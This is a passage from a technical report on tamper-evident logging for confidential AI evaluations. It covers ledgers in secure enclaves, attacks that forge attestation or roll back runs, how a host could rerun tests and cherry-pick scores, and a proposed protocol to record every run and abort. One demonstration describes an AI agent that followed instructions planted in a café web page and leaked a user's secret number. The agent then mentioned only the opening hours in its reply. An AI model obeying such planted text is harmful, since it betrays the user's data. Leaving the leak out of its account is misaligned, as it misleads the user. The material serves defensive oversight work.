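The provider can still publish a harmful version, but has to leave a signed record that any auditor can find. As with certificates, someone has to check the log to catch the harmful version. A receipt can also show that a version was the newest one when the service issued the receipt, which stops a host from running an old version with a known security hole.

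The prototype runs on CCF in SGX enclaves and registers 1,550 statements per second. It also logs its own software. An auditor can replay its ledger and compare it with receipts that others hold. This requires a copy of the ledger, so Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues recommend keeping copies with different organisations. Like any other enclave, the service is vulnerable to a broken chip, which could make it issue receipts for statements it never logged.

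The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has turned the idea into general standards under the name SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines the architecture and became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues) defines the format for receipts and has the same status. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, a specification of how programs communicate with a SCITT service was in the final editing queue in summer 2026. The IETF group had also requested publication of a document on CCF's receipts.

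An evaluation log could use these formats, because a SCITT service records signed statements without interpreting their contents. But each statement has a single issuer, so an event that needs both parties, such as "release authorised", would need two statements.

Apple and Google already publish records of the software in their AI clouds. Shiina and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute as an example of distributing the expected software measurements through a transparency log. Google's Private AI Compute handles phone requests that need a larger model than the phone can run. NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired, reviewed it in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). In a statement printed in that report, Google says it publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic.

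Publishing hashes doesn't yet let outsiders confirm that a phone has reached a server running one of those programs. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Its servers also rely on a central system inside Google to check attestation reports and issue tokens confirming them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google itself could still decide to expose their data. That much control would be unacceptable to an evaluator who distrusts the host.

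### What broken attestation destroys

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues distinguished a bug inside one enclave, which an investigator can trace to logged software, from a broken processor, which may sign attestation reports for software it isn't running. They expected bugs to be more common.

In 2025, in attacks called WireTap and TEE.fail, academic researchers with physical access to a machine recovered the keys that Intel's current server processors use for attestation, which let them forge reports. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That may reassure a customer who trusts the cloud company's buildings and staff, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose test runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer has physical access to them.

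If attestation fails, the ledger's secrecy fails too. An attacker can present a fake node that claims to run the approved software on a protected chip. The members see a valid report and have little reason to refuse it. Once they admit the node, the other nodes give it the ledger secret and the service's private key. The attacker can then read the private entries and sign receipts for a different history. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in particular data centres, which makes a fake node harder to introduce but doesn't help if the attacker owns the data centre.

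A fake evaluation enclave would do even more damage. The parties would send it the weights and prompts, and it could run the test ten times and log one run. No ledger or witness could detect this, because the attacker would have replaced the program meant to record the start of each run before using the prompts.

Checkpoints and receipts that outsiders saved before the attack are still useful as evidence, because they rely on hash functions, not on the chip. A regulator with the signed root of the three-event ledger can still show that a later five-event ledger contradicts it. Data recorded only as salted commitments also stays hidden after the attacker decrypts the ledger, provided the salts were never in it.

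But an attacker with the service's private key can also backdate a false checkpoint, so readers can't tell which of two conflicting checkpoints is genuine. A witness's cosignature would show which one is, because it carries the witness's own date and the attacker doesn't have the witness's key.

### Assigning blame after a break-in

*IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of CCF designed for cases where the enclaves have failed. It can identify who falsified the ledger, but it cannot restore secrecy. Each member runs one or more nodes, called replicas, and signs a statement accepting responsibility for each replica's key. The replicas sign the messages they use to agree on each batch of entries, and the ledger stores these signed messages alongside the entries.

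Let N be the number of replicas and f the largest whole number below N/3. The system works correctly if no more than f replicas misbehave, and every receipt carries signed messages from N − f replicas. Two contradictory receipts must therefore share at least (N − f) + (N − f) − N = N − 2f signers, which is always at least f + 1. With four replicas, f is 1 and each receipt needs three signers, so any two receipts share at least two. Any replica that signed two contradictory receipts has misbehaved, and its signatures prove it. The same counting applies to witnesses, but IA-CCF uses it to assign blame after the fact, and it holds even if all the replicas misbehave.

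Suppose the evaluator saved a receipt showing "run 1 closed without a result" at position 2. A year later, all four replicas produce a ledger with "run 1 finished" at that position. An auditor compares the receipt with the ledger and finds at least two replicas that signed both versions, and the members responsible for those replicas are held accountable.

The replicas could refuse to hand over any ledger, so Shamis and colleagues rely on an outside enforcer, such as a court or an arbitrator. The members agree in a contract to produce the ledger by a deadline and to accept penalties if they don't. An honest but slow member could therefore also be punished.

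Their prototype processed 47,841 transactions per second with delays below 70 milliseconds, compared with 51,209 per second without receipts. For a joint evaluation, its limits have more to do with people than with speed:

- If one cloud company runs every replica, the method can blame only that company.
- Somebody must hold a receipt that contradicts the ledger. If the developer and the evaluator agree to hide a run, neither will come forward with one.
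- An auditor may have to repeat the logged operations to check their results, and needs to read the entries to do so. Entries that contain only commitments would keep the audit from exposing the test.
- The prototype doesn't assign blame to a replica that withholds a receipt.

### Two genuine ledgers

A split view is possible even if every chip and program works correctly. A host can start two separate ledgers with the same approved software, and both will pass attestation. The evaluation enclave writes to one, and the host shows the regulator the other.

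Shiina and colleagues prevent this by having each ledger create a key pair when it starts and keep it permanently. The enclave that writes the entries is tied to one ledger's public key and reports that key when asked. Readers accept only records signed under the same key. An evaluation plan could name the ledger's key in the same way.

This protects the parties but not a later reader. If the parties abandon a bad run in one ledger and start again in another, the final report will name only the second ledger, and all its signatures will be valid. An outsider needs to know which ledgers existed. Requiring the parties to register each new ledger's key in a public, witnessed log before using it would be one way to show this.

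### What each arrangement asks people to trust

The parties can choose a log with witnesses, a ledger in enclaves, or a combination in which outside witnesses also sign the enclave ledger's checkpoints. Howard and colleagues' 2023 design for CCF does not include outside witnesses. Its receipts prove only that an entry is included, so adding witnesses would require the ledger to give them consistency proofs between its signed roots.

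| | Witnessed log | Enclave ledger | Enclave ledger with outside witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view for all readers | Enough honest witnesses | The chip maker, the host's physical security and the ledger's code | Either the witnesses or the enclaves |
| Secrecy of entries | The writers, who must hash or encrypt entries before submitting them | The chip maker, the host's physical security, the code, and fewer than k members cooperating | Same as for the enclave ledger |
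| Refusing entries that break the rules | The operator; readers can find bad entries later | The ledger's code | The ledger's code |
| Outsiders needed before each run | Enough witnesses online | None | Enough witnesses online |
| After someone forges attestation | The log is unaffected | The attacker can read entries and sign a second history | The attacker can read entries, but honest witnesses refuse the second history |

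None of the three is safe without some care by the readers, who must always check that they have the right log or ledger.

Supporters of enclave ledgers can point out that a joint evaluation already trusts enclaves with the weights and the prompts, so trusting them with the log requires little extra trust. An enclave ledger also doesn't have to wait for outside organisations' witnesses, most of which are still test services. It can enforce rules that witnesses cannot, such as refusing to record "run 2 started" until the end of run 1 is recorded, and it can show each party only the entries meant for it.

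People who favour witnesses can answer that the problem is relying on the same hardware to protect both the prompts and the record. An attack on the chip that exposes the prompts can also let the attacker rewrite the record that would show when and how this happened. Outside readers have no secrets in the enclave and no reason of their own to trust it, and they may consult the record long after somebody has broken the chip. A witness that holds one checkpoint per log doesn't depend on the enclave hardware.

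Witnesses have the stronger case on the integrity of the record, and enclaves on secrecy and enforcing the rules. The two methods protect against different failures, and combining them adds only a few seconds to an evaluation. The parties could further reduce the damage from a broken chip by putting only commitments in the ledger and running its nodes on processors from more than one manufacturer, but a single forged node could still expose whatever the ledger encrypts.

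## Confidential AI evaluations and what they recorded, 2024 to 2026

Several groups have run AI evaluations in enclaves or built systems that log what an enclave does with private data. One hypothetical case is enough to compare their records. The host cuts the power during run 1, run 2 finishes, and the parties publish the score from run 2. A year later, a reader looks for evidence that run 1 happened.

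### The 2024 pilot

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, which used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

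Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, alongside an invented "mock" version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock versions and submitted it with policies on what data could go in, what could come out and when the code could run. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave, a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip (GPU), then received both assets over encrypted channels. It sent the result only to the researcher who had started the job, erased its remaining data and shut down.

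The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The parties spent the rest agreeing on the computation. A restart that needs the same approvals could take much of that time again. Parties in a longer evaluation will therefore be tempted to approve several runs in advance or let the enclave resume by itself, and either makes an extra attempt easier to overlook.

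Both organisations could read a "distributed log" of the project's actions before they gave final approval. The paper on the pilot doesn't explain who could alter this log or whether it would include an execution that crashed. In the test case, the two organisations would know about run 1 because their servers would have sent the assets twice, but an outside reader would have only the score.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot gave useful feedback but missed its central goal because neither organisation had put a real secret into the enclave.

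### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a transparency log. They wanted someone who uses a model to be able to check that this same model obtained a particular score in an audit. Their audit works as follows:

1. The enclave starts, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation report with its public key and the hash of its software.
2. The developer checks the report and sends the model, encrypted for that key.
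3. The auditor checks the report and sends the test code and prompts in the same way.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of its software, and computes a single result.
5. It publishes the result, followed by an attestation that is meant to tie the result to the hashes of the model and the test. Then it shuts down.

When a user later talks to the model, another enclave fetches that attestation from the log and stops if the model's hash differs.

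The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to four bits per weight, with 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The accuracy figures below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Setting | Accuracy | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 51.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
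| No enclave, 4 cores | 52.6% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 48.6% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 58.9% | 202 | $0.12 |

They put the cost of using an enclave at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure is actually the ratio between a processor without an enclave and a GPU. Their own prices make the enclave 48 times as expensive as a GPU. They expected enclaves with GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times.

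The first three rows come from the same compressed model and the same test, but the scores differ by up to four points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the smaller differences between these settings to random sampling. Anyone who could choose which of the three results to report could report 52.6% instead of 48.6%.

The pseudocode in the appendix does publish a report at the start, in step 1. That report is little help in counting runs, because the enclave issues it before the model and prompts arrive, and it identifies neither. Schnabl and colleagues also don't list it among the items they place in the transparency log. Even if it were logged, the test case would produce two launches and one result, and a reader couldn't tell whether the unfinished launch was a failed run, a run of another model, or a launch that received no data.

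The enclave doesn't wait for proof that the log has accepted the report. The host carries the enclave's messages, so it could pass the report to the two parties without logging it. In step 5 the result leaves the enclave before its attestation does, and a host operator who dislikes the result can stop the run in between. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who restore old snapshots of a virtual machine but excludes denial of service, which would include cutting the power.

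One line of the printed pseudocode also needs correcting. The enclave attests the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, although the accompanying text says the attestation covers all three. Unless developers add the result's hash, a host could publish a different result beside a valid attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. They note that this weakens secrecy, because a single broken enclave would leak the model and the prompts. Using several enclaves would also produce several valid scores for one audit, so the plan would have to specify in advance which score counts.

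### The Gemini evaluations of 2026

On 27 August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model in an enclave with prompts that Google could not see. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two evaluators took part:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
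- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. The parties followed the procedure of mutual checks, encrypted uploads and joint approval described at the beginning.

Parties cannot easily review each other's code if it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let a party black out parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions. For example, the hidden code could add two matrices but not open a network connection. Google could not apply this fully to Gemini, because rewriting the model's software with only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code could not be inspected.

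Two other limits concern attestation. Google publishes the expected measurements and the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports. Google developed the model, owned the machine and vouched for its software, so an evaluator worried about Google seeing its prompts had to rely partly on Google's word.

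AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff scored them, so the enclave did not compute the score. Attestation can therefore support a claim about how the answers were produced, but not about the score. An evaluator that holds all the answers can score them several times and choose the scores it prefers. A log for this kind of evaluation would need separate entries for the release of the answers and for the score, and the plan would have to specify the scoring rules in advance.

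Trask and colleagues don't describe any log of runs or aborts. They also don't say which party launched the enclave in either evaluation, although only that party could switch it off. In the test case, only the two parties would know about run 1. This mattered little in 2026 because a hidden restart could not have improved any published figure. They published neither scores nor the number of prompts.

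Their next plans make a record more important. They want to spread larger models over many machines, where hardware fails more often and uploading the weights again after each failure takes longer. The obvious remedy is to let the enclave save its progress, but that would also let the host roll it back to an earlier state.

They also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model altered its own weights or test environment, because the hash would no longer match. Ordinary attestation measures software only as it loads, so designers would have to add checks that continue during the run. Regulators would want to know about this kind of abort more than any other, but the halted machine could not report it.

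### CORDE and logging before disclosure

The most complete example of an enclave that logs before it acts comes from outside AI evaluation. Shiina and colleagues designed CORDE (Confine-or-Declare Enforcement) for AI agents that handle private data in an enclave but need outside services such as web search. CORDE applies commit before release to every outgoing message, so the user's data stays inside unless a ledger already holds an entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.

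In one demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent followed it. The agent's reply to the user mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the ledger recorded the outgoing request, including the number, and the provider could not hide that record.

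Seven rules, three for the enclave and four for the ledger, make that evidence hard to avoid:

| Part | Rule | What the provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | It sends data out only after the ledger confirms an entry with the same contents and recipient | Send the data and never log it |
| Enclave | It uses one ledger throughout and truthfully reports that ledger's public key | Log to one ledger and show the user another |
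| Enclave | It never exports the key to saved conversations | Decrypt the conversations elsewhere |
| Ledger | It confirms an entry only after committing it | Crash the ledger after an early confirmation |
| Ledger | A successful read returns every entry committed for that user before the read began | Leave out an awkward entry |
| Ledger | It creates its own key pair and keeps it for life | Swap the ledger for a new one under the same name |
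| Ledger | It releases the key to saved conversations only to approved enclaves that use this same ledger | Reopen a conversation in an enclave that logs elsewhere |

The ledger's public key identifies it, and users check that their enclave reports the expected key before they send anything. That check covers only the enclave the user is talking to. CORDE saves conversations in encrypted form, and the provider could later try to open one in a new enclave that reports to a ledger the user doesn't know about. To prevent this, the ledger releases the key that decrypts the conversation only after it verifies the new enclave's software and confirms that the ledger key in the enclave's settings matches its own.

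A joint evaluation could protect its weights and prompts in the same way. Anyone who wanted to repeat the test secretly would then have to use an enclave tied to the agreed ledger. This alone would not limit the number of runs, because the ledger would release the key to every such enclave that requested it. Shiina and colleagues don't describe a ledger entry for key releases. An evaluation ledger would have to add one so that each launch was recorded.

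CORDE's readers can detect missing entries because the ledger numbers each user's entries from 1. When a user requests their entries, the ledger signs a statement containing the newest number and a random value the user has just chosen. If the newest number is 7, the user must receive valid entries numbered 1 to 7, so they would notice if an intermediary withheld the third. They would also notice an old answer because it would contain the wrong random value.

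### CORDE's measurements

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE with Qwen3-32B, an open model, on an H100 in an AMD-based enclave. The ledger ran on three CCF nodes. The workload was AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Every call to these services left the enclave and needed a ledger entry.

| | Same system without logging | CORDE |
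|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tasks solved | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Calls to outside services per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time per task spent on logging | none | 0.80 s |

Logging lengthened a task by 0.44%, which looks small because the model needed about two and a half minutes per task. At 43 milliseconds per entry, logging an evaluation's 500 prompts one at a time would take about 22 seconds. The low success rate was the same in both systems, so it reflects the model and the agent's settings.

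In a separate test with 1 KB entries, the ledger reached its limit at about 880 entries per second. Raising the number of simultaneous clients from 64 to 256 did not increase throughput, but it raised the 95th-percentile confirmation time from 153 to 399 milliseconds.

The researchers also checked the ledger against an independent record, the requests received by the server that simulated the outside services. Each of the 13,402 requests matched exactly one ledger entry, including the tool name and arguments. When the researchers forced ledger commits to fail, the enclave sent nothing. They present these tests as evidence that the implementation works, not as a formal proof.

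This comparison is possible because every disclosure has a recipient who can count it, but an aborted run may not send anything. In the test case, CORDE's ledger would contain the release of run 2's score and usually nothing about run 1. If run 1 had already called an outside service, its entries would stop without explanation. The ledger can also record a disclosure that never happened, if the system crashes after committing the entry but before sending the data.

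### What CORDE assumes, and how it can lose its records

CORDE's threat model has a provider who wants to see private data but will not do anything that users could detect, for fear of losing their trust. That is plausible for a company with many customers. It is weaker for a joint evaluation, where a developer might prefer an unexplained error to a published bad score. The design also rests on these assumptions:

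- The enclave hardware is sound, and the operator cannot clone the ledger's protected memory or return it to an earlier state.
- Users have reviewed the software or trust somebody who has. Shiina and colleagues wrote a checker that examines the agent's code for forbidden ways out, and it took under eight minutes. It does not examine the program that runs the model, which users must trust to keep data inside.
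- Somebody reliably publishes the expected software hashes and the ledger's public key. A separate transparency log could do this, but CORDE doesn't include one.
- Side channels, such as the timing of messages, are out of scope.

If two of the ledger's three nodes fail and lose their memory, no majority remains, and CORDE does not try to recover the ledger. Shiina and colleagues chose not to rely on the recovery shares that CCF offers. A replacement ledger starts with a new key, and requests for the old records return an error. The key to the saved conversations is also lost.

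This strictness ensures that CORDE never presents a shortened history as complete, whereas restarting from a surviving copy can drop recent entries. But the provider runs all three nodes and can destroy the ledger on purpose, and users cannot tell that from an accident. The parties to an evaluation should therefore save the signed evidence for each entry as soon as the ledger commits it. Anyone who knows the ledger's key can still verify that evidence after the ledger is gone. Shiina and colleagues mention personal copies and a read-only archive as possible extensions.

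### Receipts and reports written at the end

Other designs produce a record only when a piece of work is complete. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a standard receipt for a single answer from a model in an enclave. The enclave signs each receipt, which contains hashes of the model, the request and the response, a hash of the enclave's attestation report, the time and a sequence number.

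If an evaluation run stops after 200 of 500 prompts, the enclave has already signed 200 receipts. In a second run it signs 500 more and restarts the numbering, because the sequence number resets whenever the software restarts. If the host deletes the first 200 receipts, the remaining series looks complete. Even a gap in the numbers doesn't make a receipt invalid under Tsyrulnikov's draft. Someone who had kept a receipt from the first run could still prove that the enclave had answered a prompt then, and a different attestation hash would point to a separate launch. But no one is required to keep that receipt, because Tsyrulnikov leaves transparency logs to a later version.

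These receipts would need changes before evaluators could publish them from a confidential evaluation. The hash of the request has no salt, so outsiders could use it to test guesses about the secret prompts. The receipts also cover only the main processor, and the draft forbids presenting them as evidence that the GPU was running in its protected mode.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design for a public funding agency that scores applications with a secret model and scoring guide. Before the run, the agency logs one hash of the application as submitted and another of a cleaned version, from which software has removed hidden text and similar tricks. The enclave checks the cleaned version against the log before scoring it. It then signs a bundle with these hashes, the score, the time and its attestation report, and the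 agency writes the bundle to a Merkle tree log. A signed statement in another log fixes the approved model and scoring guide in advance.

If an application had a logged hash but no bundle, the log would reveal that a scoring run was due and never reported. It would not reveal repeated runs, because the hash is logged early and identifies the application, not the launch, so one hash and one bundle are consistent with any number of attempts. The bundle also leaves the enclave before the agency logs it, so the agency can read a score, discard it and run the model again. Bicakci considers an insider who alters a score after the run, which the signature exposes, but the signature doesn't expose an insider who discards the whole bundle. He gives no measurements because he hasn't reported a working system.

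*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) collects the evidence of an AI agent's session, signs and timestamps it, and adds it to a Merkle tree log. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. It recorded every expected call to models and to one type of tool, but on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false session that no later check would detect. The same person could leave an unwelcome session unsealed.

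### Resuming an interrupted run

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) has the strictest rule for interruptions, although the study used no enclave. It tested whether language models give consistent judgements when they grade other models' work. Zhu and Zhang fixed the list of calls and the pass marks in advance. Their software wrote to a log before and after every call, recording hashes of the request and response, the time and the number of retries. It counted each attempt towards a call limit before making it, so failed calls counted too. One campaign planned 3,312 calls under a limit of 3,632.

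An interrupted run could resume only if its log exactly matched the beginning of the planned list. Once a run was complete, the software stored hashes of all the run's files, so a later check would reveal any change.

If the power failed during the 500-prompt evaluation while the model was answering prompt 213, the log would contain 212 finished prompts in the planned order. Under the rule, run 2 would continue at prompt 213 and keep the earlier answers. The host could not rerun prompt 40 just because the model had failed it.

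Under the prefix rule, the host gains much less from a deliberate crash because it can repeat only the prompt in progress. In the earlier example with a 70% pass rate, reporting the better of two full runs gained about six prompts. Under the rule, even a host that knew the model was about to fail would gain only 0.7 prompts per crash on average, so it would need more than eight crashes to match one complete restart. The rule would be weaker for an enclave that handles 32 prompts at once, which might have to repeat up to 32 after each crash.

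The rule doesn't protect against rollback, because an older copy of the log is also a prefix of the plan. A host that restores the copy from prompt 100 can have the model answer the next 112 prompts again, and the log will still pass the check. The enclave therefore has to compare its saved log with a checkpoint that the host does not control.

Zhu and Zhang had no such outside checkpoint. They kept the log in their own directory, so readers must trust that they didn't delete a run before storing the hashes. They have some claim to that trust, because they published results that ended their original project. When they repeated the same 100 requests a day later, they got the same full ranking from the model in only 78 cases, and their plan required 99. They kept the failures in the count, disclosed every abandoned attempt and reported 52,988 calls in total.

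Identical requests to shared online services often produced different rankings, even on the same day. Running the model on a self-hosted server, with software designed to give the same answer regardless of other traffic, helped only while the server was quiet. Heavy simultaneous use raised the disagreement between rankings more than eightfold. This instability is relevant to how much a restart can change a score.

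CORDE (Shiina and colleagues) used the same kind of setting and ran its tasks one at a time. The two systems it compared produced identical requests, tool calls and final answers in all 723 tasks. If an evaluation enclave could achieve this, a host would gain nothing by rerunning the evaluation, since the second run would repeat the first. The result comes from one model on one GPU, and processing prompts one by one is slow. Parties who want to rely on it could run harmless practice prompts twice before they register the plan, and record in the plan how far the two sets of answers agreed.

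## How runs, aborts and restarts could be logged without revealing their contents

If a host had cut short a run in the enclave evaluations of 2024 to 2026, an outside reader would have had no clear evidence of it. The protocol proposed below is meant to provide that evidence. Most of its parts come from published designs, but some of its rules are new, and nobody has built or tested it.

One design uses a confidential ledger for each evaluation, outside witnesses that cosign the ledger's checkpoints, and an adjudicator, such as a regulator or an arbitrator, whom both parties accept. The developer encrypts the weights, the evaluator encrypts the prompts, and each keeps its key on its own key server. A key server releases its key only to an enclave whose start entry is already in the ledger. If the developer is also the host, it already has the weights, so only the evaluator's key server stops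 it from running the test in secret. If the evaluator is the host, the developer's key server prevents secret runs.

Shiina and colleagues store the key to saved conversations in the ledger. Separate key servers are safer in a joint evaluation, because ledger members who pool their recovery shares can read what the ledger stores, including that key.

### Published parts and new ones

*SCITT-Refusal-Events* (Kamimura, 2026), an individual draft at the IETF, addresses the problem that an AI system's refusal to answer usually leaves no record that outsiders can check. It requires every logged attempt to have exactly one outcome, either a denial, a generated answer or an error. An evaluation can use the same rule with "run finished" and "run closed without a result" as the outcomes. The rule covers only logged attempts, so here the key servers force the host to log the attempt first.

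| Rule | Published basis | New in this proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaves the enclave until the entry describing it is in the ledger | Shiina and colleagues, Kaptchuk and colleagues | Nothing |
| A decryption key waits for a log entry | Ryan, Kaptchuk and colleagues | Two keys, one from each party, and a fresh entry for every launch |
| Every attempt has exactly one outcome | Kamimura | A later enclave records the outcome if the first one has died |
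| A restart needs a logged request and a reason | Burke and colleagues | Both parties sign the request, and neither knows the score |
| Each entry contains a hash of the previous one | Kaptchuk and colleagues | Nothing |
| Outsiders hold only checkpoints | Mih | Nothing |
| Dummy entries hide the number of events | Mih, who defines no scheme | One entry every ten minutes, real or empty |
| Each reader has a separate, numbered list of entries | Shiina and colleagues | A list for the adjudicator |

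### What an entry contains

Every entry has the same fields, and the writer leaves unused ones blank.

| Field | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | One of the six types in the seven-event example, "progress" or "empty" | The enclave, the parties or the ledger |
| Run number | 1 for the first start, 2 for the second, and so on | The ledger |
| Previous entry | The commitment that the tree stores for the evaluation's previous event | The ledger |
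| Software measurement | Hashes from the attestation report, the firmware version and the public key that the enclave created at launch | The attestation report |
| Model and test set | A salted commitment to each | The plan |
| Result | A salted commitment to the score | The evaluation enclave |
| Reason | A salted commitment to an explanation of an abort or a restart | The parties |
| Time | The number of the ten-minute slot | The ledger |
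| Signatures | Those of the enclave, or of both parties | The signers |

The ledger counts the runs itself because a host could give a new enclave any number. The firmware version is included because processors with old firmware may have known security holes. Kaptchuk and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could list the newest version on a ledger, so that an enclave won't run on a processor with out-of-date firmware.

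An enclave has no trusted clock, so it doesn't write the time. A device could also hide information in the last digits of a timestamp. For that reason, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper on how rival states could check each other's AI computing, leaves timestamps out of the monitoring devices' messages and has the recipients note the time instead. In an evaluation, the ledger assigns the slot, and the dates on the witnesses' cosignatures confirm it.

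Each entry takes up 8 KB. Two quantum-resistant signatures of 2,420 bytes each fill more than half of that, and padding fills the space left by the other fields. The ledger encrypts and stores the entry, and puts only a salted commitment to it in the Merkle tree. Its enclave reads the event type, run number and measurement to enforce the rules, but it never receives the salts for the model, the test set or the score.

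### The seven events under these rules

**Event 0** is the registration of the plan, which both parties sign. The plan contains the commitments to the model and the test set, the approved software measurement, and the ledger's public key. It also sets the number of restarts allowed, the permitted reasons for them and the length of the logging period, and it names the adjudicator and the witnesses. The parties put the ledger's public key in a public, witnessed log before the first run.

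**Event 1, run 1 started.** The host launches an enclave, which creates a key pair and requests a start entry from the ledger. The ledger checks the attestation report, compares the commitments with the plan and confirms that no other run is open. Once a cosigned checkpoint covers the entry, the enclave sends the inclusion proof to both key servers. Each server releases its own key only once per start entry, after confirming that the entry names the requesting enclave's public key.

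**Event 2 closes run 1 without a result.** The power fails during run 1, so the enclave cannot log its own abort. The host launches a second enclave, which tries to log "run 2 started", but the ledger rejects the entry because run 1 is still open. The second enclave must log event 2 first, with a commitment to the parties' explanation. If nobody launches a second enclave, the ledger writes the closing entry itself at a deadline set in the plan.

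**Event 3** records the start of run 2. It works like event 1 but adds a restart request signed by both parties, which the ledger counts against the limit in the plan.

**Event 4 records that run 2 finished.** The enclave computes the score, commits to it and signs the entry with the key named in event 3. The ledger rejects a result signed with any other key. The enclave also encrypts the score and its salt for the adjudicator and stores this copy in the ledger, in case the enclave crashes before the release.

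**Event 5, release authorised.** Both parties sign without seeing the score, so neither can refuse to sign because the score is bad. The enclave then sends the score and the salt to the recipients named in the plan. It also leaves encrypted copies for them in the ledger, so a host that blocks a recipient's message only delays it. Each authorisation permits one release. Shiina and colleagues' software library enforces this limit for outgoing messages in general by turning each confirmed entry into an object that the program can use only once.

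**Event 6, evaluation closed.** The ledger rejects this entry while a run is open. It records the totals, here two starts, one abort, one finished run and one release. After that, it accepts no start entries under this plan, and the key servers release nothing more.

### A host that kills, clones or rolls back the enclave

What the host gains from each attack depends on when it strikes. The table covers a host that doesn't control the chip maker.

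| Moment | Kills the enclave | Launches a clone | Restores an old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before event 1 is in the log | No gain, since the enclave has no keys | The clone has no keys either | No saved state contains keys |
| After event 1, before the keys arrive | The log shows an abort, although the model saw no prompts | Both key servers refuse, because event 1 names another public key | The restored enclave has a new key pair, and the servers refuse it |
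| While the model answers the prompts | The log shows an abort | The clone must close the open run before it can start its own, and the first enclave can then no longer report a score | The same as a kill |
| After the last answer, before event 4 is in the log | The log shows an abort, and nobody has seen the score | As above | The same as a kill |
| Between events 4 and 5 | The adjudicator has a copy of the score and can supply it after event 5 | The clone cannot sign as run 2 | The log already contains the commitment to the score |
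| After event 5 | The ledger has the recipients' copies | The authorisation covers only the logged result | As above |

The rule in the second row can penalize an honest host. If the power fails a second after event 1, the host uses up a restart even though it gained no information. The alternative would be to trust somebody's claim that the model hadn't started yet. A reader who sees nine such aborts should be suspicious even if every explanation sounds reasonable.

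A run that lasts for days needs to save its progress, which brings back the rollback problem. To prevent rollback, the enclave can fill each ten-minute slot of an open run with a "progress" entry that contains a commitment to its newest saved state. After a crash, the next enclave closes the run and starts a new one, and it must refuse to continue from any state except the last one logged.

The host can then force a repeat of at most about ten minutes of work, or 50 prompts if the model answers 500 in 100 minutes. If the host could somehow tell how those 50 had gone, it could kill the enclave only when they had gone worse than average. With a 70% pass rate, each kill would then add about 2.6 passes to the score on average, but it would also leave an abort in the log. Without that knowledge, repeating the 50 prompts gains the host nothing on average.

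### A host that hides an entry or shows two logs

As in CORDE, the ledger numbers each reader's entries and signs the newest number, so the reader can tell if an entry is missing. Chaining the entries gives a second check. Event 6 contains the commitment to event 5, which contains the commitment to event 4, and so on back to the plan, so a reader who has event 6 can tell whether the other six are genuine and complete.

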